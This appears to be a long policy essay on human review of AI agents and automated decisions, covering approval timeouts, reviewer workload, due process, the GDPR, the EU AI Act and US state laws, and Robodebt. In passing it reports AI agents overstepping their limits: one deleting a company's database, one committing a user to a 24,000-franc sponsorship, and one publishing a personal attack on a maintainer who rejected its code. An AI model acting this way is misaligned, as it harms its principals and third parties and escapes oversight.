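Any checkpoint that relies on a person needs a rule for what happens when that person doesn't answer. Lawyers for the Texas detainees asked a district court for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April 2025. It had not ruled by 3:02 p.m., when they appealed. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal, saying in part that the lawyers had given the judge only 42 minutes to act. The Supreme Court counted 14 hours and 28 minutes, and held that the district court's silence had the practical effect of a refusal because the detainees faced imminent removal. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the judge had been working diligently and was reasonably waiting for the government's response.

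Treating the silence as a refusal let the detainees take their request to a higher court. An approval system can similarly pass an unanswered request to another reviewer after a set time. The agent also needs a rule for what to do while it waits, and the best rule depends on the effects of waiting.

Suppose an agent is about to pay an $8,000 invoice when it finds that the supplier's bank details have changed. About 10% of such changes are fraudulent, and the employee who checks them has gone home. If the agent rejects a genuine invoice, the delivery will be late, which will cost the firm $600. If it holds the payment overnight, the firm will owe a $50 late fee.

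Suppose a hospital's agent has prepared an order for an antibiotic that a patient urgently needs. An old record mentions a possible allergy to it, and the doctor who must confirm the order doesn't answer.

| If nobody answers | Changed bank details | Urgent antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Average loss of 0.9 × 600 = $540 | The infection may get worse |
| Proceed | Average loss of 0.1 × 8,000 = $800 | The patient may have a severe allergic reaction |
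| Take an interim step | Hold the payment overnight, at an average loss of 0.9 × 50 = $45 | Call another clinician, ask the patient about the allergy and have an alternative drug ready |

Holding the payment is clearly best if somebody can check the details in the morning. Paying without the check would be cheaper only if fewer than about 0.6% of such changes to bank details were fraudulent. Even then, a firm that always pays when nobody answers would give fraudsters a reason to send new details at night.

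The antibiotic decision is harder because waiting also does harm, and nobody can take back a dose. The interim steps are easy to reverse, but they don't treat the infection, so they help only while the patient can safely wait. The hospital needs a list of clinicians who will answer within that time. It may also need a protocol, written by clinicians beforehand, specifying which drug a nurse may give if nobody on the list answers in time. Without these, the software's default setting would in effect determine the patient's treatment.

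An organisation should treat an affected person's silence as a lack of objection only if it has good reason to believe that the notice arrived, and it should still let the person object later. Michigan's fraud system treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud, although many claimants had never seen it.

### How many reviewers it takes

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of autonomy from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. Confirming every action takes more people than an organisation might expect, and many requests go unanswered because there are too few reviewers.

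Suppose ten agents each raise 40 requests an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. That makes 400 requests and 200 minutes of review every hour. Three people working without a pause provide only 180 minutes. If each reviewer can spend 45 minutes of every hour on reviews, the organisation needs five.

With three reviewers who never pause, the backlog grows by 40 requests an hour. After eight hours, 320 are waiting, and a new request waits about 53 minutes for an answer. If the agents go ahead when nobody answers in time, about one action in ten eventually goes unreviewed; if they refuse, about the same share fails because there are too few reviewers. The reviewers will also get tired. At 120 requests an hour, each of them reaches the fiftieth in 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after that many prompts.

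The organisation could save time by reviewing similar requests in batches, or by reviewing plans and individually checking only the actions that software flags as exceptions. The table compares these methods using illustrative times.

| Method | Work each hour | Reviewer time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 400 requests at 30 seconds | 200 minutes | Dangers that take longer than 30 seconds to find, and patterns across requests |
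| Batches of 20 | 20 batches at 3 minutes | 60 minutes | One bad request among 19 ordinary ones |
| Plans and exceptions | 20 plans at 4 minutes and 20 exceptions at 2 minutes | 120 minutes | Harmful actions that the plan omits and the software fails to flag |

Batching leaves only nine seconds for each request. It also delays the work, since an agent that raises 40 requests an hour takes half an hour to fill a batch of 20. But a reviewer can see patterns in a batch that they might miss in separate prompts, such as 20 payments of $490 to the same new account when the approval limit is $500. Software can help by grouping requests by recipient and highlighting unusual ones. Large or irreversible actions should stay out of batches, because a reviewer could easily approve one along with the rest.

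Some evidence suggests that it is worth looking for flaws in an agent's plan early. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The study doesn't show that a human reviewer would have noticed the flaws.

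The time saved by reviewing plans depends on how many exceptions the software flags. In the table it flags 5% of the 400 requests. If it flagged 20%, the reviewers would need 160 minutes for the exceptions and 80 for the plans, which is more than the 200 minutes they would need to spend 30 seconds on every request. The two methods take equal time at 15%.

For actions it can fully undo, the organisation can review a random sample afterwards. If the agents take 400 actions an hour, checking 5% of them for two minutes each takes 40 minutes of reviewer time every hour. This will miss most mistakes, but it gives an estimate of how often the agents are wrong, which the organisation needs to decide what to review beforehand. The estimate takes time. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 160 actions per eight-hour day will include a mistake about once every six working days.

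## Legal duties of private principals

A private employer or airline could omit all of these reviews without violating the U.S. Constitution. The Due Process Clauses restrict only governments, a limit known as the state action rule. A private firm's duty to review what its agent does must usually come from a statute, a contract or tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm.

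### The state action rule

The Supreme Court said in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019) that a private body occasionally counts as the state, for example when it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, when the government compels it to take the action, or when the government acts jointly with it. When an agent refuses a claim or cancels a booking through a company's own software, the case will rarely fit any of these examples, unlike the attachment of Doehr's house.

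Heavy regulation doesn't make a private company subject to constitutional due process requirements. *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Company v. Sullivan* (1999) concerned Pennsylvania workers injured on the job. State law let insurers withhold payment for their medical treatment while an outside reviewer decided whether it was reasonable and necessary. The workers wanted notice and a chance to respond first. The Supreme Court held that the private insurers' decisions were not acts of the state, even though the state had authorised and regulated the practice, so the workers had no due process claim against the insurers.

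### Two stopped payments

Suppose Ruth receives $1,600 a month in disability benefits from a state agency, and Paul receives the same amount from a private insurer. Both payers use the same AI agent. In each file, the agent finds a doctor's note that the patient "can work from 1 March", overlooks the next line, "if surgery succeeds", and stops the payment.

Ruth has constitutional rights against the agency, whether the agency built the agent or bought it. Under *Mathews*, the agency should tell her its reasons and let her respond before it stops the money, though the full hearing can come later. If she depends on the benefit for food and rent, as the New York welfare recipients did, she has a good argument under *Goldberg* for a hearing first. In this case, a short reply quoting the second line might be enough.

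Paul has to start with his policy. If he has it through a private employer, ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, usually applies. The insurer must give him written reasons, allow him 180 days to appeal, and have a different person reconsider the claim without deferring to the first decision. But the insurer can stop paying while he appeals. If Paul later sues and wins, he can recover the unpaid benefits, but generally not the value of a house he lost while waiting. Pasquale (2021) notes in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that the Supreme Court has gradually interpreted ERISA to make courts defer to the people who run benefit plans, so winning may also be hard.

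If Paul bought the policy himself, state law governs it, and many states let customers claim further damages from an insurer that had no reasonable basis for refusing to pay. He could receive more money than Ruth, who might get only back payment. But he would still have no income from the policy in the months when he was most likely to lose his home.

Private insurers can provide review before a loss when the law requires it. Under the federal rules for employer health plans, a plan that wants to cut short an approved course of treatment must warn the patient early enough to appeal and get a decision before the cut takes effect. The rules don't protect Paul's monthly income in this way.

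### Laws in force and laws to come

Several statutes give people some protection against automated decisions by private firms. Most cover particular kinds of decisions, and about half of the duties in the table have not taken effect yet.

| Law | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose personal data an organisation uses | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Applies since May 2018 |
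| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom a high-risk AI system could harm | A provider supplies a high-risk system | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to a decision based on certain high-risk systems | Legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | Probably of little use before December 2027 |
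| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | Individuals dealing with someone else's automated system | The individual's own mistake, with no opportunity to prevent or correct it | In force in every state except New York |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | An automated output that materially influences an adverse decision in one of seven fields | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
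| California Senate Bill 947 | Employees | An employer relies solely or primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone | Starts on 1 July 2027 |

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows a solely automated decision with significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

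In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever its software recommends. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and roughly how scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

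The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant could not have required either company to explain her score, because the lender didn't know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

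The same reasoning should apply when an agent recommends stopping a payment and an employee approves without looking at the file. A high approval rate wouldn't by itself prove that the employee failed to look, so a court would also need to know what evidence the employee examined and whether they ever disagreed with the agent.

Article 22 requires a human to be involved before a decision only when none of its exceptions applies. If Paul lived in France, his insurer might argue that automated decisions were necessary for the contract, let the agent stop his payment, and offer human intervention afterwards. The article sets no deadline for that intervention and does not suspend the decision. Paul could complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority could fine the insurer up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

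Article 22 also covers some harms to strangers. If Tom's airline were subject to the GDPR, he could argue that its system had ended his booking without human involvement. He would have no such claim against Maria, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI legislation that took effect in July 2026, and the existing text applies unless the EU adopts the change. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already loosened the rule through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

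### Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act's requirements depend on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. Agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A coding agent usually isn't, so the Act's oversight duty would probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

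Article 14 mainly requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This lets them review an action, but the article doesn't generally require them to review each one before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

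After a decision is made, Article 86 entitles the affected person to a clear explanation, from the organisation using the system, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't suspend or reverse the decision. It would cover Ruth if she lived in the EU, because the list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits. Paul's position is less certain because, for insurance, the list mentions risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, which doesn't clearly include stopping a disability payment.

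These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law in force since 27 July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its starting date is less clear. But it depends on the high-risk classification, and a claimant would be unwise to count on it before the high-risk duties begin.

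The delay might give regulators time to explain how the rules apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on AI agents or their use of tools. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

### Mistakes made with an electronic agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose Dana means to order 10 boxes of tiles from a shop's automated system but types 100. She can cancel the order if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions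 for returning the tiles, and not have used or benefited from them.

If the system had asked Dana to confirm "100 boxes, $2,400" and she had clicked yes, she would have lost this right. Section 10 therefore encourages shops to add a confirmation step, but customers who click yes without reading are worse off than if there had been no such step.

The section is much less useful to someone whose own agent makes the mistake. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

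Even where the Act applies, Heyneman would have trouble using section 10, because his own agent made the mistake and the other party was apparently a person. The Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents form without any individual knowing about them. He would have to rely on other law, for example by arguing that the agent had no authority to commit him or that the businessman should have realised something was wrong.

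Consumer law has a similar gap. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Christoph Busch's argument that EU disclosure rules assume a person will read and weigh product information. These rules accomplish little if an agent makes the purchase.

### Colorado's right to human review

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions that replaces one from 2024. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

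The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review more strictly than most rules do. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output, although the firm need not reveal source code or other trade secrets. Approving a one-line prompt would not satisfy this definition.

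But a person can request this review only after an adverse outcome, and the firm has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Before the decision, the firm has to give notice that it uses automation, but a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain what happened and how to request a review. Someone whose payment stops on 1 March might hear nothing more until 31 March, the day before April's rent is due. The law sets no deadline for finishing the review and doesn't require the firm to keep paying in the meantime.

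The law mentions both public benefits and insurance claims, but it might do little for Ruth and Paul. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination, which addresses a different problem from an agent misreading one customer's medical note. Ruth's agency could argue that it isn't covered because the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado". The law also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. Depending on how regulators interpret that exclusion, it could apply to a system like Michigan's, whose victims badly needed human review.

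Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Affected people get no new right to sue but keep their existing claims. The legislature provided $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the state's lawyers would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in effect for only half of that year, but the funding is still very little for rights that only one office can enforce. The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and the review by 1 January 2027, and those rules could settle some of the uncertainties.

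### California's rule on dismissal

California's SB 947, which requires human review before a decision takes effect, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before because he considered it too broad, Bloomberg Law reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a statement from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the sponsor called the measure the first of its kind in the nation.

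From July 2027, a Californian employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must first corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it.

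This protects employees against a manager who would otherwise approve the dismissal without reviewing it, but it doesn't let them respond before the decision. When the employer announces the dismissal, it must notify them that it relied primarily on an automated system and tell them whom to contact. They can then request a description of their own data. A school security guard with the same job protection as Loudermill would have a constitutional right to respond before being dismissed. This law gives a supermarket guard no such opportunity, even if the guard is the only person who knows that the system confused two shifts.

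The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and remedies include reinstatement and a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The penalty alone may not deter much. If corroborating a dismissal takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, an employer saves $180 by skipping it. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $50. Reinstatement is a stronger deterrent because the employer may have to find a place for someone it has already replaced.

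Earlier drafts in CalMatters' record went further by letting workers sue for damages and covering "deactivation", which means cutting a worker off from a platform such as a delivery app. The final version refers to employees and drops deactivation, so it probably excludes many people who work through apps as independent contractors.

### Whether a person can waive review

A principal can waive checks on their own agent, but the law is stricter when a firm asks a customer or employee to waive review of the firm's decisions about them.

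American courts allow people to waive constitutional rights to a hearing, but they look at how the waiver was made. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement in which a company waived its right to notice and a hearing before judgment on its debt. The company had lawyers, had negotiated the agreement and had received something in return. The Court warned that the result might differ for a standard contract imposed on a much weaker party. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Court refused to treat small print about repossession in consumers' sales contracts as a waiver of a hearing.

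Pasquale imagines a state offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a machine learning program end their benefits without appeal. The state can't make the loss of process a term of the benefit itself, because the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Loudermill*. Pasquale worries that courts might still uphold a separate agreement. He thinks they should refuse to enforce it, partly because people in urgent need can't properly weigh a right they may need later.

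The deal is hard to judge even for someone with time to think, because the claimant almost certainly doesn't know the program's error rate, though the state may. Suppose the program wrongly ends 4% of benefits each year, an appeal would correct three-quarters of those mistakes, and each uncorrected mistake costs the claimant $20,000. The right to appeal is then worth 0.04 × 0.75 × 20,000 = $600 a year, but the state pays only $240 for it. Accepting makes sense only if the error rate is below 1.6%.

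The deal could also hurt other claimants. If most people accept it, the state may begin to suspect that those who refuse want an appeal because they have something to hide. Pasquale compares this to job applicants who list their grades. Once enough applicants do, employers assume that anyone who leaves grades out did badly, and keeping grades private is no longer a real choice.

Defenders of such deals reply that adults should be free to trade a right they value little for money or a faster decision. This is reasonable when the possible loss is small and both sides know the error rate. The legal doctrine Pasquale mainly relies on limits the conditions governments may attach to benefits, so it doesn't bind a private insurer. A legislature that wants to protect customers of private companies therefore has to bar them from waiving the right.

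The existing statutes vary:

- Under the GDPR, a person can consent to an automated decision but keeps the right to human intervention and to contest it.
- The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't let parties contract out of the right to escape a mistaken order.
- California's law lets a union waive its protections in a collective agreement, if the waiver is explicit and the agreement meets certain other conditions.
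- Colorado's law has no clause on waiver, which leaves the question to other law.

Whatever Maria waived in her contract with her agent's developer, Tom would still have any claims he had before.

### A duty to ask before acting

People who have no contract with the principal often have to rely on tort law. California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that it acted autonomously. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It will let people claim for private data that a defective product destroys, but not for data used professionally, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

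Neither law settles how a court should divide responsibility between a user and a developer. In June 2026, Yao proposed treating a user who sets a goal and lets the agent choose the means like a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Since software can't pay damages, Yao would usually place liability on the developer or the organisation that deployed the agent without adequate limits.

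Before taking a high-risk act, an agent would have to describe it and get the user's affirmative confirmation. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, commits significant money or has legal consequences. Courts would examine the log to find out whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had taken a high-risk act without confirmation. If the log was missing or incomplete, a court could hold that against whoever controlled it.

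This would have suited Heyneman's case. He had asked for meetings, and a prompt would have alerted him to a 24,000-franc commitment that he did not know about and had good reason to refuse. A user could relax the duty by choosing an autonomous mode, and might bear more of the responsibility if they did so knowingly. But Yao would not let a general permission to "send replies autonomously" cover false accusations against a stranger.

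The duty might reduce developers' liability much more than it reduces harm. Suppose agents would commit 100 wrongful acts, each causing $10,000 of harm, and developers would be liable for the full $1 million. Suppose a confirmation prompt then stops 14 of these acts, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The other 86 cause $860,000 of harm. If courts assign half of this to the users who approved the acts, developers pay $430,000, so their liability falls by 57% while the harm falls by only 14%.

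Yao acknowledges that users may get used to the prompts and that nobody has tested the standard. The required description of the act may work better than the raw commands the testers saw. But Yao presents as an advantage that judges could check whether a safeguard exists without understanding machine learning. A developer could pass that check with a prompt that almost nobody reads. Courts could ask for a measured catch rate instead, but that would make the standard harder to apply.

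As with the gym booking, a confirmation prompt protects a third party only if the user rejects the action. Yao describes a software maintainer who rejected an agent's code and then found that the agent had published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator reportedly had not read the attack before it was published. A confirmation duty would have given the operator a chance to stop it, but an operator annoyed about the rejection might have approved it.

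The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, has a similar limitation. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer agents to have documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope from their users, and to keep records of their actions. The records might help someone like the maintainer prove what happened, but the authorisation would still come only from the user.

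## Where the balancing test fails

Where the law leaves the choice to principals, many will decide how much review an agent needs by weighing the burden of review against the harm it might prevent, much as courts do under *Mathews*. This works tolerably for ordinary decisions, but it depends on assumptions that are often false, starting with the one that somebody knows how often the agent is wrong.

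### Unknown error rates

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency can't weigh a risk of error it has never measured. An agency that adopts an AI system without testing it exposes people to an unknown risk of losing their benefits, and the paper argues that this probably violates due process. It would therefore treat evaluation as part of the process that the Constitution requires.

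Researchers asked the public chatbots of 25 American states how to file for unemployment benefits, and 14 gave a useful answer. Only eight could explain which documents a person needs, and six gave a relevant answer about someone who had quit because of ill health. Georgia had claimed that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, failed all three questions.

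Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and these did better overall. On a harder set of 11 questions, Mississippi's and Indiana's each got ten right, while South Dakota's got three. Florida's gave the correct rule, that a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those of their best quarter. But it then answered that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when the rule required only $4,500.

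A few questions can't show how many claimants such answers misled. But a person who believed Florida's chatbot might never apply. There would then be no denial to appeal, so the reversal statistics that the Supreme Court debated in *Mathews* would not include the mistake.

Wisconsin used a machine-learning model to clear a backlog of unemployment claims. The model could approve a claim or leave it for an employee, but could not refuse one. An official said the model had made no mistakes. The state's auditors found that the agency had relied on its initial tests, and that the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over six months.

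The errors in Wisconsin were probably payments to people who did not qualify. But suppose a system for stopping benefits had the same weekly error rates, each wrongful decision cost someone $1,000, and a review caught half of the mistakes. The review would be worth $27.50 a case in the best week and $134 in the worst. If it cost $60 a case, it would be required under the balancing test in the worst week but rejected in the best.

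The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has shown that an agency can measure the accuracy of its answers. It began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974. In 1978, Congress's auditors made test calls and found that about 87% of the answers were correct. They improved their questions and sampling over the next decade, and in 1987 they found 38% of answers wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed their methods and set up its own programme of test calls in 1988, which the auditors checked and found reliable. By 2023 the IRS reported an accuracy of 90.4%.

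The IRS also tested software that guided its staff through the questions to ask. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors noticed that nobody had checked whether the staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund more of the experiment without further tests. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an agent needs the same check, because the pair may perform quite differently from either alone.

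Critics could fairly object that agencies rarely test the people whom AI would replace. If only the AI has to pass a test, an agency may keep a worse human service because nobody has measured it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They would let agencies run small pilots without first doing a full evaluation. Agencies would measure the human service alongside the software and use more demanding tests where mistakes do more harm.

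Better data would therefore fix most of this failure. It helps most when the right answer is known, as it was for the test calls. If an agent judges whether someone is too ill to work, two careful doctors may disagree about the answer, so the agency can measure only how often the agent agrees with them.

### Procedures that nobody uses

The balancing test can also overvalue a hearing by assuming that people will attend it. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, September 2026) criticises American courts for treating the opportunity to contest a case as sufficient even when hardly anyone can take it. Most civil cases in state courts now set a company or government agency with a lawyer against a person without one. In the Los Angeles court the paper describes, nearly 92% of landlords and 13% of tenants had lawyers in eviction cases in 2023.

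Roughly nine out of ten people sued for a debt never answer the claim, and about 40% to 50% of tenants facing eviction fail to respond or appear. About 70% of debt cases and 20% to 30% of evictions end in a default judgment, which the court enters against a party who doesn't take part.

Some people who default in debt lawsuits owe the money and sensibly decide not to spend time or more money fighting. Others never received the papers or didn't understand them. In Los Angeles, court lawyers review certain proposed default judgments in debt cases before a judge enters them. Researchers found that even after this review, more than 10% had legal defects that should have prevented the judgment or substantially reduced it. Another 30% had problems serious enough that the creditor should have had to amend or refile the papers.

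A hearing is worth less when few people with a good case attend. If it corrects 80% of the mistakes made about people who attend, but only 10% of the people with a good case attend, it corrects 8% of all mistakes. An agency that uses 80% in its calculation will overestimate the hearing's value tenfold.

Marcus and colleagues blame a long habit of idealising the adversarial contest, in which two parties argue before a passive judge. Twentieth-century lawyers on the left and the right praised it as a protection against arbitrary officials. Courts then judged government agencies by the standard of ordinary lawsuits, but seldom asked whether those lawsuits were fair. The weakness was already visible in a 1965 study of several hundred people refused welfare, only two of whom knew enough about the hearing process to use it.

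One proposed remedy, "mediated adversarialism", keeps the hearing but gives the judge and the court more to do. Suppose a tenant complains about a broken heater but doesn't mention having given the landlord the notice the law requires. A passive judge would rule for the landlord, but an active one would ask whether the tenant had reported the problem and explain how to submit any messages to the landlord as evidence. The court would also audit samples of its decisions and correct recurring errors without waiting for appeals.

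The idea combines two proposals from the 1970s. Friendly, who wrote the list of hearing elements, suggested that the decision-maker should investigate the facts in some kinds of mass justice. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who studied disability claims, wanted agencies to take responsibility for accuracy through standards, audits and training.

Defenders of *Mathews* can reply that the test already allows all this, because it covers "additional or substitute procedural safeguards", not only hearings. Marcus and colleagues agree, and rely on *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A South Carolina court had jailed a father for failing to pay child support, without establishing whether he could pay. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a free lawyer in that case, but that the court should have used other safeguards. These were notice that his ability to pay was the main issue, a form asking about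 his finances, a chance to answer questions about them, and an express finding that he could pay.

So the formula can accommodate the criticism, but courts have rarely used it that way. No court since *Turner* has relied on the decision to impose further duties of this kind on judges or courts. Marcus and colleagues also concede that judges with crowded dockets may not have time to investigate, and that judges' questions will reflect their own guesses about what a person wants.

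Instead of just collecting more data, the organisation should have to look for the facts most likely to change its decision, whether or not the affected person replies. An agent could help by searching records and asking follow-up questions in thousands of cases. Before stopping the tenant's benefit, for example, it could search the agency's scanned post for a letter that nobody had added to the file. But the agency shouldn't let the same agent decide which facts help the tenant, for much the same reason that the Court in *Goldberg* didn't trust caseworkers to present a recipient's side.

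### Robodebt

Even people who use the procedures and win may change nothing for anyone else. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It used fixed rules, not a language model. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave a total for a longer period, often a year. If the person didn't provide payslips or other details, the government divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as their actual income.

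Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while receiving benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person is billed A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

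People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year, and other members also rejected debts based on averaging. The government generally accepted the result for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else.

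The government could do this because the tribunal's first-level decisions were private and did not bind it in other cases. An appeal would have taken the question to a level that publishes its decisions, but the government did not appeal Carney's rulings. Someone who received a bill the following week would have had little chance of learning that the tribunal had rejected the method used to calculate it.

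Losing individual cases also cost little. Suppose an agency sends out 10,000 invalid bills for A$2,000 each, 1% of the recipients appeal, and they all win. The agency gives up A$200,000 and can still collect A$19.8 million. Even though the appeals tribunal decided every case correctly, it corrected only 1% of the harm.

Madeleine Masterton brought the first Federal Court challenge in early 2019, but the government recalculated her debt as zero, so the case ended without a ruling on the method. Deanna Amato also sued that year. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that Amato's debt was invalid and stopped relying on averaging alone. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the scheme had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million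 of it.

More data would not have prevented this. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. The government's own tribunal later ruled against averaging too.

An individual case finally ended the scheme, and courts can sometimes correct a system directly. Ho and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Missouri, where people lost food assistance because they could not reach an understaffed agency for a required interview. The judge ordered continuing supervision of how quickly the agency answered calls and offered interviews. But courts often concentrate on what happened to the people who sued. The federal case over Michigan's fraud software dealt largely with the notices sent to a few claimants, and little with how the agency had designed and supervised the system.

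A different rule could have stopped Robodebt sooner. When an organisation loses a case for a reason that applies to others, it should have to suspend the method in all of them or promptly appeal in public. Better notices and faster hearings would have helped more people escape the Robodebt bills, but no procedural improvement would have made the bills valid, because the government had no right to use the method.

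### Interests without a price

Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), published the year *Mathews* was decided, that the test's focus on accuracy "conceives of the values of procedure too narrowly". A procedure can also treat people with dignity by letting them take part in decisions about their own lives.

Suppose two agencies both make mistakes in 5% of cases, but only one lets people respond to its reasons before it stops a benefit. If the responses never change a result, that agency's procedure is a waste of money under the balancing test. Mashaw would say that the other agency still wrongs people, including those who don't qualify, because it doesn't listen to what they have to say about a decision that matters to them.

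An economist might respond by putting a price on participation. If people would pay an average of $40 to be heard, the agency could add $40 to the value of every hearing. This would change some close decisions, but people with little money can't offer much for anything, so the calculation would give the least weight to the dignity of the poorest claimants, who often have the most at stake.

Treating participation as an unlimited right also causes harm. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, criticise rules that require the same safeguards for very different uses of AI. A benefits agency might use AI to turn scanned forms into text, to find relevant documents, or to decide claims without human review. A right to opt out makes sense when AI decides claims. But if many people opted out of software that only checks for blank answers, the agency would have to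 run two systems, and everybody might wait longer.

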